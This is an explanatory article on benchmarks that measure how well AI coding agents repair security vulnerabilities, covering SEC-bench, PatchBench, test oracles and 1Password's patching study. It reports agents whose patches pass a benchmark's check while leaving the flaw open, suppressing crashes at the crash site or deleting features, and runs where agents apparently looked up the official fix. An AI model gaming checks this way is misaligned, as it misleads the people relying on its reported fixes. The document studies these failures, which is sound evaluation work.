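# Measuring how well large language models repair security vulnerabilities: success rates, attempts and timeouts

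## What a vulnerability repair test does and records

A vulnerability repair test measures how well an AI system can fix security flaws in software. Researchers give a language model a program with a known flaw, let it read and edit the code, and check whether its change removes the flaw. They repeat this over a few hundred flaws, together called a benchmark, and publish the share that the system fixed. When Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark SEC-bench, the best system they tried fixed about a third of the flaws. By September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, had measured a system that passed nearly all of SEC-bench, at least by the benchmark's own check.

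### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Meta gave a small example in April 2025, when it released a repair benchmark called AutoPatchBench. A function written in C sets aside room for eight characters and copies the user's input into that space without checking its length. A longer input runs past the end of the space and overwrites the memory next to it. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the overflowing bytes carefully may be able to do worse. The patch, which is the change to the source code that removes the flaw, takes two lines. The first copies at most seven characters, and the second marks the end of the text.

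An overlong string of As crashes that function, so the string is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. A C program that misuses memory doesn't always crash and may keep running on corrupted data with no visible error. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops it at the moment of misuse and prints a report with the type of error and the call stack, the chain of functions running at the time. The call stack shows where the program failed, but the mistake that caused the failure can be in another file.

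A CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability, such as CVE-2022-1276. A CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifies a type of mistake. For example, CWE-787 is writing outside the bounds of a piece of memory, and CWE-416 is using memory after the program has released it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to read, edit, build and test code. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the task, tools and limits, and collects the patch at the end. (Lee and colleagues use "harness" more narrowly, for the scripts that build a project and run its PoC.) Published scores are nearly always for a combination of agent software and a model, such as OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

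### One SEC-bench task from start to finish

One task in SEC-bench is CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Shen and colleagues trace how it works. mruby compiles a Ruby program into simpler instructions, then runs them on a virtual machine. The compiler lays out a call's arguments one by one if there are 14 or fewer, but has to pack 15 or more into an array. For one kind of assignment, it compares against the wrong number, so 15 arguments can get through without being packed. Given a count of 15, the virtual machine treats the first argument as the address of an array and reads memory out of bounds. The developers fixed the comparison in the compiler, but the sanitizer's call stack contains only functions from the virtual machine.

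The agent starts inside a container, an isolated system that holds mruby's source code from before the fix, along with the compilers and the sanitizer. The command `secb build` compiles the project with the sanitizer switched on, and `secb repro` runs the PoC against the result. The agent also receives the original bug report with its call stack. Lee and colleagues removed any ready-made patches from these reports by hand but left in the discussion between reporters and developers, reasoning that a working engineer would have it too.

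The model is instructed to make the smallest change to non-test files that prevents the reported crash. The instructions also list these steps: explore the code, find the cause, compare two or three possible fixes, edit, build, run the PoC, and revise until the crash is gone.

The model then works in a loop. It writes a command, such as a search for the function at the top of the call stack. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. In the mruby case, the search starts in the virtual machine, and the model has to work backwards into the compiler to find the wrong number. After each edit, the model can build the project and run the PoC again, as often as its limits allow.

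The run ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit. The original experiments limited OpenHands and SWE-agent, another agent program, to 75 steps per task and to $1.50 of model use for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or $1.00 for the other two models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. After the run, the harness collects the agent's changes as a diff, a text file that lists the lines added and removed.

A grading script applies the diff to the vulnerable code, compiles it and runs the PoC again. If the project builds and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability, the task counts as resolved. Nobody reads the patch, and the script does not run the project's own regression tests, so a patch that only stops this one crash can also pass.

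### What a run leaves behind

A complete record of one run has these entries:

- the outcome, and for a failure the stage at which the patch failed
- the number of patches the agent submitted
- the number of steps it took
- the elapsed time
- the cost, in money or in tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge for model use)
- the reason the run stopped: the agent finished, or a limit on time, steps or spending cut it off

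Most papers publish the first entry as a percentage and some of the others as averages, which leaves out much of the detail. Lee and colleagues sorted their failed runs into four groups: no patch at all, a diff in the wrong format, a patch that broke the build, and a patch that compiled but left the vulnerability in place. For OpenHands, 62% of the failures were badly formatted diffs. On one flaw in the multimedia program gpac, it changed about 7,000 lines, while SWE-agent and a third agent, Aider, each changed fewer than ten. Formatting errors therefore accounted for a large part of OpenHands's failures in 2025, but with only a success rate, readers would have mistaken them for poor security engineering.

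The reason an attempt stopped also matters. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing PoCs for browser engines and the Linux kernel, which is a different task from patching. It found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it completed. The agent therefore looks strong if timeouts are excluded but weak if they all count as failures.

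Papers use "attempt" to mean at least three things. A run is one start of an agent on a task, with no memory of earlier runs. A submission is one patch handed to the checker during a run, after which the agent may get feedback and try again. A step is a single model turn or tool call within a run. An agent on SEC-bench may take 75 steps and test a dozen drafts against the PoC but make only one submission, because grading happens once, at the end.

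Meta's account of its patch generator describes attempts inconsistently. The generator prompted a model for a fix, built it, ran the crashing input and sent any error message back to the model. After five rounds without success, it started over with a blank context, up to ten times. Meta calls each start a "trajectory" and each restart a "retry", but describes the same result using "retry counts", "iterations" and patches that worked on the "first attempt". A reader who wants to compare that result with SEC-bench must first work out which of these terms corresponds to a run.

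### How Lee and colleagues built SEC-bench

A repair test needs vulnerabilities that can still be reproduced, and these are scarce. Lee and colleagues started from 38,201 entries in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Of these, 4,836 had enough documentation to work with, and 898 came with a sanitizer report. The team then used AI agents to rebuild each case. One agent got the old version of the project to compile, a second found or wrote a working proof of concept (PoC), and a third put together a clean reference patch from the developers' commits. Their success rates were 81.7%, 39.4% and 69.2%, each counted only over the cases that had passed the previous stage. This left 200 verified vulnerabilities, or 22.3% of the 898 candidates. The average cost was $0.87, though the paper's accounting can be read as giving this figure per candidate or per verification.

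Two authors inspected the remaining cases by hand. In 17 of them, the reference patch did not apply properly or did not stop the crash, so the team had to start from a different version of the code.

The average project in these tasks has 482,000 lines of code, but the average reference patch edits 17 lines, in one or two files. All the projects are in C or C++, and three of them (gpac, ImageMagick and mruby) supply 95 of the 200 tasks. All the flaws are ones that a memory sanitizer can detect, mostly out-of-bounds reads and writes, uses of freed memory and uses of null pointers. This is a narrow range of security flaws compared with *CWE-bench* (2026), which injects flaws into real projects and covers 185 CWE types. The way the tasks were built also favours flaws that an AI agent could reproduce in 2025. Only two of the 48 candidates from the PHP language became tasks, largely because the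 agents could not get the PoCs to work.

Lee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of their three models, inside each of the three agents on all 200 tasks. OpenHands resolved 34.0% of them. *VulnResolver* (2026), which tests a later repair system on the same tasks, reports 31.5% for SWE-agent and 23.5% for Aider. The 2.5-point gap between first and second place probably means little. When Lee and colleagues ran a cheaper pairing, SWE-agent with o3-mini, five times on a subset of 80 tasks, the average was 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. They took this as a sign that their values were sound, though the spread is wide compared with a 2.5-point gap.

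### From 15% to 97%

The earliest success rate that people still cite is Google's. *AI-powered patching* (Nowakowski and Keller, 2024) describes the company's pipeline, which found sanitizer errors and picked the file most likely to need a change. It then asked several models in turn for a fix ("a few attempts" each), tested the results and sent the fixes that passed to human reviewers. An early baseline model repaired around 5% of the bugs, and a Gemini model with extra training on several thousand past fixes repaired 15%.

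Google's 15% fix rate is for errors that sanitizers caught while the company's ordinary unit tests were running, in C/C++, Java and Go code. Meta later described it instead as a fix rate for fuzzing crashes, which are found by feeding a program partly random input until it breaks. Google's pipeline was in working use, and human reviewers rejected 10 to 20% of the generated changes before the owners of the code saw them. Nowakowski and Keller do not say whether the 15% counts patches before or after this review. The figure is a fair indication of where the field stood in January 2024, but it cannot be compared directly with a SEC-bench score.

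SEC-bench had 200 CVE tasks, and since 2025 its maintainers have added 100 from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. The dated scores therefore cover two different sets of tasks.

| Published | System | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Lee and colleagues) | 200 CVE | 34.0% |
| January 2026 | *VulnResolver* with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 200 CVE | 67.5% |
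| July 2026 | AgenticRepair | 200 CVE + 100 OSS-Fuzz | 73% |
| September 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (Shen and colleagues) | 200 CVE + 100 OSS-Fuzz | 97.3% |
| October 2026 | EviRepair with DeepSeek-4.1-Flash | 200 CVE | 95.5% |

The July row comes from *AgenticRepair* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which reports fixing 220 of the 300 tasks. The paper compares this with the old 34%, but that score covered only the 200 CVE tasks, and the OSS-Fuzz tasks are mostly easier. In *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Codex with the model GLM-5.2 scored 49.0% on the CVE tasks and 88.0% on the OSS-Fuzz tasks.

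The easier tasks can't account for the jump to 97.3%. A pass rate of 97.3% on 300 tasks means about eight failures. Even if all eight were among the 200 CVE tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed 96% of those tasks, against 34.0% for the best system of 2025. Shi and colleagues report a similar rate on the CVE tasks, 95.5%, for their own system, which uses a different agent and a different model.

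The rise is real in the sense that agents now pass a check they used to fail, but several things changed at once. The models are newer, and that alone made a large difference. In the *VulnResolver* experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 49.0% with only a basic workflow. Spending limits are also higher. Shen and colleagues allowed $5 per task, while the original experiments allowed $1.50 or less.

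Repair agents are now used outside research. In July 2026, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would attach patches from CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, to eligible bug reports for C and C++ projects. Each patch has to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's functionality tests, which is a stricter standard than the one behind the 97.3%. For now, Google engineers also review the proposed patches themselves.

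Shen and colleagues are cautious about their own score because they suspect that some of the patches only suppress the crash and that others reproduce fixes the model had already seen in training. How much repair skill a score like 97.3% reflects also depends on how many runs the agent had, its time and budget limits, and which vulnerabilities were in the set.

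## When a patch counts as a success

A repair system's success rate is the number of vulnerabilities it fixed divided by the number in the test. Deciding what counts as fixed is the hard part. Researchers call the check, or set of checks, used to decide this the oracle. SEC-bench's oracle only builds the patched code and replays the proof of concept (PoC). A stricter oracle can roughly halve the success rate for the same patches.

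Papers also differ in what they count. The survey *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines two rates. The "test pass rate" is the share of patches that block the exploit and pass the functional tests. The "success rate" is the share of vulnerabilities for which a tool wrote at least one patch equivalent to the developers' own. If a tool writes five patches for every vulnerability, and each time one is equivalent to the developers' patch and the other four fail the tests, its test pass rate is 20% and its success rate is 100%.

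### Six checks

*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Hossain Shezan and colleagues, 2025) says an effective security patch must fix the vulnerability, introduce no new bugs, and preserve the program's existing functionality. Nobody can test these conditions on every possible input, so benchmarks rely on partial checks. The table lists the common ones, roughly from weakest to strongest.

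| Check | A patch passes if | What it can miss | When it can reject a good patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | the project compiles | everything about security | the build fails for an unrelated reason |
| PoC | the known malicious input no longer triggers the vulnerability | other inputs that reach the same flaw; broken features | the script mistakes an ordinary error message for a crash |
| Regression tests | the project's existing tests still pass | behaviour that no existing test covers | a test is unreliable or too sensitive to harmless changes |
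| Developer's tests | the tests that the maintainers added with their own fix pass | gaps in the maintainers' fix or tests | the patch solves the problem in a different but valid way |
| Further crashing inputs | related inputs found by fuzzing no longer cause a crash | paths the fuzzer did not reach; flaws that never crash | the fuzzer hits a separate, older flaw |
| Unchanged output | harmless inputs give the same output as in a correctly patched version | inputs outside the sample | the output varies from run to run |

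A patch can pass a stronger check and fail a weaker one, so a thorough benchmark combines several. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that even a patch that passes the PoC, the test suite and a round of fuzzing can leave the defect reachable by another route.

Many benchmarks check patches much less thoroughly. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Two, ARVO and ExtractFix, rely on a single exploit input, as SEC-bench does. VJBench, a Java benchmark, runs the project's existing tests but never runs an exploit.

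The PoC check is easy to get wrong. Some flaws crash a program only occasionally, so Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times. Their script also ignores ordinary error exits, because a correctly patched program may reject a malicious input and exit with an error. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) classifies each PoC result as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test files count as inconclusive. Without this third category, a patch that broke the test setup would look like a successful repair.

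Flaws that never crash the program need a different check. With broken access control, for example, a web application lets one user read or change another user's data, which no sanitizer can detect. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) pairs each vulnerability with a program that attempts the forbidden action and another that carries out legitimate ones. The legitimate actions matter because some generated patches blocked the attack by denying access to every user.

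### Two patches for PHP's range() function

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. Le and colleagues describe a flaw that crashes the program on the call `range(9.9, [])`, whose endpoints are a decimal number and an empty array. PHP has an internal number for each type of value. To check whether both endpoints were text, the vulnerable code added their type numbers and compared the sum with twice the number for text. The type numbers for a decimal number and an array add up to the same total, so the function treated both endpoints as text and tried to read text that wasn't there.

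PHP's maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which throws an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

However, PHP deliberately accepts a number together with a numeric string, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert `'0'` to a number and return a list of numbers. The call does this under the maintainers' patch but fails with an error under the defensive patch. The maintainers' fix included a test that compares the result of this exact call with the expected list. Of the checks that Le and colleagues ran, only this test distinguishes the two patches.

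### Developer's tests and three Claude models

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 112 vulnerabilities of this kind from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They included a case only if the maintainers had added a meaningful test with their fix and the fix passed all four of the study's checks (build, PoC, regression tests and developer's tests).

They then ran one agent program, OpenCode, with each of three Claude models. The agent received a description of each flaw and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the PoC.

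| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's tests | Passed the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit still failed the maintainers' test. The regression tests were little help in spotting these patches, because nearly every patch passed them, whichever model wrote it.

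From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 points and the PoC rate by 12.5. These figures don't support the claim by Le and colleagues that the developer's-test rate improves "only marginally" with newer models, and more slowly than the PoC rate. The gap is still large, at 29.5 points, but it narrowed with the newest model. Each model ran only once on each vulnerability, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

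### Good patches that fail the developer's test

A vulnerability can have more than one valid fix, but maintainers write their tests with their own fix in mind. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), who want benchmarks to use these tests, acknowledge that besides security, the tests can reflect where the maintainers located the cause, which strategy they preferred, and even details of coding style. A patch could fail for any of these reasons and still be safe.

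Le and colleagues accept the point and treat the success rate on the developer's tests as a lower bound on patch quality. This puts the share of good patches for Opus 4.7 between 60.7% and 90.2%.

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how far to trust such tests. Its benchmark has 100 Python vulnerabilities, each with the project's own functional tests and a security test taken from the maintainers' fix. Six repair systems produced 119 patches that passed the security test, and 104 of these also passed the functional tests. Two authors read all 104 and judged 98 equivalent to the maintainers' fix. The other six patches passed the tests but left out conditions that the maintainers had handled.

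So the combination rarely accepted a bad patch. The manual review covered only accepted patches, so we don't know how often the combination rejected a good one. Bui and colleagues suspect that some of the 15 patches that failed the functional tests were correct and failed because the tests were brittle. They also told the systems which files and lines the maintainers had changed, which probably made unusual fixes less likely.

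Another response is to rewrite the tests. *PatchEval-Verified* is a revised benchmark of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. Its maintainers reworked the tests so that a valid repair can pass without reproducing the official patch or following a particular strategy. They also strengthened the tests that check whether the vulnerability is still exploitable.

A correct patch can be counted as failing a developer's test that never ran. Le and colleagues found this with Fiber, a web framework written in Go. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, correctly fixed the cause of the flaw, then rewrote an existing test to cover the new behaviour and added an import to the test file. The maintainers' fix also rewrote that test and added the same import.

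The harness used `git apply` to insert the maintainers' tests. This command searches a file for the original lines and replaces them. The agent had already changed those lines, so the command applied none of the changes, and the harness recorded a failure on the maintainers' tests.

Le and colleagues addressed test collisions by restoring the affected files to their original state before adding the maintainers' tests. They also recommend reporting any remaining collisions as test pipeline errors, separately from failed patches. In one complete run, collisions appeared in as many as 32% of cases. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for general software repair, inserts its tests in the same way and does not handle collisions.

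### A patch at the crash site

Comparing a program's output with that of a correct version avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't matter where or how a patch fixes the flaw. This kind of check can find, for example, the mruby vulnerability from the previous section, CVE-2022-1276, in which a compiler mistake leads the virtual machine to treat a call's first argument as an array.

In the case Shen and colleagues describe, an agent added a check to the virtual machine, where the crash happened, and left the compiler unchanged. The check confirms that the first argument is an array before the program reads from it. This stops the reported crash, which is enough to pass the PoC check.

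Two problems remain. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent protected only one of them, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. The patch also fails when the first argument is a real array. That array passes the new check, and the virtual machine treats it as the complete list of arguments, so the program continues with the wrong values and returns a wrong answer without crashing. More crashing inputs could expose the unprotected routines, but finding the wrong answer requires checking what the program returns.

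Patches at the crash site are common. On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the sanitizer's call stack. That is sometimes the right place, but in 92 tasks the developers had fixed the bug elsewhere, and in 64% of those the agent still changed a function in the call stack and passed the PoC.

### How PatchBench checks a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench around cases like mruby, where the correct fix lies outside the call stack. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Its scores therefore apply to a difficult group of vulnerabilities, not to vulnerabilities in general.

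For each task, the team prepared a reference patch by hand, starting from the developers' fix and removing unrelated changes. They dropped the task if the fix did not address the cause of the vulnerability. One such fix, for the graphics library Skia, only changed the format of the inputs that the fuzzer generated, so the old PoC stopped working but the flaw remained.

The validation then goes through these steps:

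1. A fuzzer called ConcFuzz runs on the vulnerable program for ten minutes. It starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the code and then branches off. The project's usual fuzzer runs for another ten minutes and explores more widely.
2. The harness runs all the resulting inputs on the vulnerable program and on the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program go into a crashing set, and inputs that crash neither version go into a harmless set.
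3. For the security check, the harness runs the crashing set on the agent's version. None of these inputs may cause a sanitizer error. The program can either reject an input or process it safely.
4. The harness runs the harmless set on the agent's version, which must not produce any new sanitizer errors.
5. It compares the output for each harmless input with the output of the reference version. Depending on the project, this means decoded values, returned objects or the contents of files.
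6. Finally, it runs the project's unit tests. The agent's version has to pass every test that the reference version passes.

Steps 4 to 6 form the semantic check, which tests whether the program still works as intended. ConcFuzz produced most of the new crashing inputs, with a median of 33 per vulnerability compared with 4 from the ordinary fuzzer.

The comparison uses the reference version because a correct fix sometimes has to change the program's behaviour. In mruby, for instance, the proper fix also corrects some calls that returned wrong answers without crashing. To avoid false alarms, the team ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose output changed between runs.

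### What the stricter checks found

The table gives the average pass rates of the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested. The rate for the full crashing set is a simple average of the 11 published figures.

| Check | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original PoC | 83.1% |
| Full crashing set | 65.9% |
| No new sanitizer errors on harmless inputs | 95.7% |
| Unit tests | 79.9% |
| Same output as the reference version | 75.5% |
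| All checks together | 45.3% |

On average, the PoC check alone overstated the solved rate by a factor of 1.83. It also hid large differences between agents. Four agents had PoC rates between 96.2% and 98.1%, but their solved rates ranged from 42.3% to 59.2%.

The semantic check would be a poor measure by itself, because an agent can do well on it by changing very little. RoboDuck, a system built for the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, stopped the PoC in 46.5% of tasks but passed the semantic check in 51.6%.

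When Shen and colleagues removed the output comparison and kept everything else the same, the average solved rate rose by 8.1 points. To check whether the comparison had rejected good patches, they read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check. None properly fixed the vulnerability.

Patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check showed four recurring patterns. The most common was an incomplete check near the crash, as in mruby. It accounted for 41 of the 81 such patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays.

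In the second pattern, the patch removes the crash but changes the program's results, because the agent edited code downstream of the mistake. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that skipped a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model.

Some agents deleted the code that crashed. Removing a duplicate instruction that frees memory can be a good fix, but Buttercup, another competition system, removed the network tool nDPI's entire feature for extracting information about encrypted connections. The least common pattern was a check so broad that it also rejected valid inputs.

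Some patches that passed every check were still incomplete. When the team reviewed accepted patches by hand, 7.1% of those from Codex (about nine of 126) and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, also a competition system, left part of the cause unfixed.

Looser checks let through many more wrong patches. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed patches that had passed all of their automatic validation and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (37.7%) to be wrong. For the more accurate competition systems, the share was 16 to 21%. One patch stopped a crash in image-conversion code but produced the wrong colours at the edges because it mishandled neighbouring pixels. The tasks and models differ from PatchBench's, so comparing these figures with its 7% shows only roughly how much stricter checks help.

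### AutoPatchBench's comparison of program states

Meta's AutoPatchBench also compares a patched program with a correct one, but it examines what happens inside the program, a method called white-box differential testing. Because the two patches may change different functions, the tool traces the chains of function calls that lead to each patch and finds the lowest point the chains have in common. At the first function above that point, a debugger records the arguments, return values and local variables. The tool repeats this on many inputs from fuzzing and looks for differences between the two programs.

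If both versions time out, the tool counts them as behaving the same. It ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name, because such fields caused false alarms. In some cases, the PoC never reached the code that the reference patch had changed, so there was nothing to compare.

Meta's 2025 results are mainly of historical interest because they come from older models and a simple patch generator that could edit only one function. About 60% of the vulnerabilities received a patch that built and stopped the crash, but only 5 to 11% received one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of program states.

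In a small test of the method, security experts compared 44 generated patches with the human-written fixes. All 44 had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, but the experts accepted only five, so the fuzzing was a weak filter. The comparison of program states accepted the same five patches and seven incorrect ones, and correctly rejected the other 32.

Shen and colleagues object that two programs can behave identically and still hold different values while running, so a comparison of internal states may reject good patches. That didn't happen in Meta's sample, but the sample included only five good patches, too few to give a good estimate of how often it would.

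### When the official fix is incomplete

Checking a patch against the developers' tests or the maintainers' own patch assumes that the maintainers got it right, which isn't always true. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file in an archive could have a name such as `../escape.txt`, which made the library write it outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path starts with the path of the target folder. But if the target was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/` also passed, because its path starts with the same characters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by including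 the slash after the folder name in the comparison. Until then, a benchmark that used the 2016 fix as its standard would have given no grounds for rejecting a patch with the same mistake.

Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote two sets of exploits for their 101 C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities and kept both hidden from the repair agents. The official fix blocks the exploits in the first set but not those in the second, which covers 40 of the vulnerabilities. A patch's score is the share of exploits it blocks, excluding inconclusive runs. A vulnerability with no accepted patch scores zero.

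Patches that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in a single pass blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks in the first set and 42.1% in the second. The team's own system, P2Patch, attacks each new patch and makes the agent fix whatever gets through. It raised the averages to 84.7% and 62.5%.

P2Patch found another working attack in 41 of its 101 runs, each time on a patch that had already stopped the original PoC. The true share of incomplete patches may be lower, because the system does not check whether a new attack is different or the same one in another form. However, the search stopped after at most four rounds, and in four runs it was still finding new attacks in the last round.

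LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, was reported to have patched 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, with each patch checked against one crashing input. Iranmanesh and colleagues could score 39 of those vulnerabilities with the hidden attacks, and only 10 of LoopRepair's patches blocked every attack that the official fix blocks.

### Partial success

Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete patch deserves any credit. Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives people false confidence. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) notes that a patch that merely passes the tests can still be useful temporarily, and proposes a score for partial success.

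Al-Maamari asked a Gemini model for five patches for each of 64 flaws from Vul4J, a collection of reproducible Java vulnerabilities. (The paper calls the model 2.0 Flash in one place and 3.0 Flash in others.) The model received the code and the type of flaw in a single prompt and could not run or test anything. A timeout removed one patch, leaving 319.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
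| Blocks the PoC and passes all functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Fails both the PoC and the functional tests | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passes the functional tests but is still exploitable | 33 | 10.3% |
| Blocks the PoC but breaks a functional test | 1 | 0.3% |

The 33 patches that leave the software working normally but still exploitable are the most dangerous in practice, because a project that ran only its ordinary tests would accept all of them.

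Al-Maamari's Security Repair Score combines the checks into one number between 0 and 1:

score = C × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × F)

C is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 if it doesn't. F is the number of functional tests the patch passes, divided by the number the human patch passes. S is 0 if the PoC still works. If the patch blocks the PoC, S starts at 1 and drops if a code scanner still reports security warnings. In practice the scanner made no visible difference, because 80 of the 319 patches (0.251) blocked the PoC and the average value of S was also 0.251.

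The average of F was much higher, at 0.832, and the average score was 0.542. That score is weak evidence of partial success, because a patch that changes nothing would compile and score 0.5 as long as the vulnerable program passes its functional tests.

Most scores were close to either 1 or 0.5, and only one patch fell between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that security repair is an "all-or-nothing" capability and that refining the prompt is unlikely to fix a failed patch. The data can't show this, because S depends on whether the PoC still works. A patch that blocks three of four attack routes gets no credit for security if the PoC uses the fourth.

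The hidden attacks used by Iranmanesh and colleagues can measure such cases, and their results suggest the opposite. In their single-pass test, the patches for 65 of the 101 vulnerabilities blocked every attack that the official fix blocks. For the other 36, the patches blocked about 39% of attacks, based on the published averages, even when missing patches are counted as blocking none.

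## The dispute over 1Password's 2026 patching study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password reported that only 26% of the AI-written patches in its study had fully fixed the vulnerability. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, replied in September that 86% of the patches it counted had blocked the exploit. Both figures describe the same experiment, but the companies defined success differently and counted different sets of patches.

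### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 patches

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with ChatGPT 5.5, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects". The study was the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, 1Password's new research team.

The team wanted flaws too recent for the models to have seen in training, so they chose six disclosed between 26 March and 12 May 2026. They also required each official fix to involve significant changes across several files, functions or code paths. The last column gives each flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10.

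| Software | What an attacker could do | CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | escape the browser's sandbox, with some action by the user | 8.3 |
| Spring AI, a Java framework | run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | gain higher privileges as a local user | 7.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging server | run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | run code without logging in | 9.8 |
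| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | run code by planting instructions for the model | 10.0 |

Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the researchers looked for flaws serious enough that defenders would want to fix them quickly and might turn to a language model for help.

The agents worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising it with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. For each vulnerability, the team wrote nine prompt templates that varied in style, instructions, and how complete and correct the information was. Each model made 20 independent runs with every combination of mode and prompt. That gives 3 × 9 × 20 = 540 patches for each model on each vulnerability, or 6,480 in total.

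### Models as graders

Mierczuk and colleagues counted a patch as a success if it closed every known exploit path without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. This strict definition is similar in aim to PatchBench's, but here language models judged the patches against the official fix.

Before counting the results, the team removed 400 runs in which the agent seemed to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080 patches. These runs were flagged in a separate check of every run's transcript.

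Both models then graded each patch, with the one that had written it starting from a fresh context. The published rates average the two sets of grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. When their grades differed, the pipeline flagged the case for a human reviewer.

The graders sorted the patches into five groups. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives separate shares for the first two groups and a combined 53.9% for the other three. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (Yamashita, 2026), a Japanese article on the study, reports that 51.5% of patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, with some doing both. These figures give the approximate split of the 53.9%.

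| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the flaw and leaves other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Closes the flaw but wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw open | about 49% |
| Closes the flaw but adds a new one | about 2% |
| Leaves the flaw open and adds a new one | about 2% |

The team had expected a success rate above 67%. Some patches in the second group rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, and others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

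More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, because they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which stops the known attack but perhaps not a differently written one. The proper fix is to replace the component with a restricted version. According to 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

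Success rates varied considerably between the six vulnerabilities, so the 26.0% average may not describe any one of them well. The large number of patches makes the estimate more precise for these two models on these six flaws, but a different six could have given a very different average.

### Prompts with wrong guidance

The team deliberately put wrong information in some prompts. Bug reports and scanners can point to the wrong code, and the team wanted to know what happens when a developer passes such a mistake on to an agent. The groups in this table may overlap.

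| Information in the prompt | Full success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted, correct information and guidance on the fix | 31% | 1Password |
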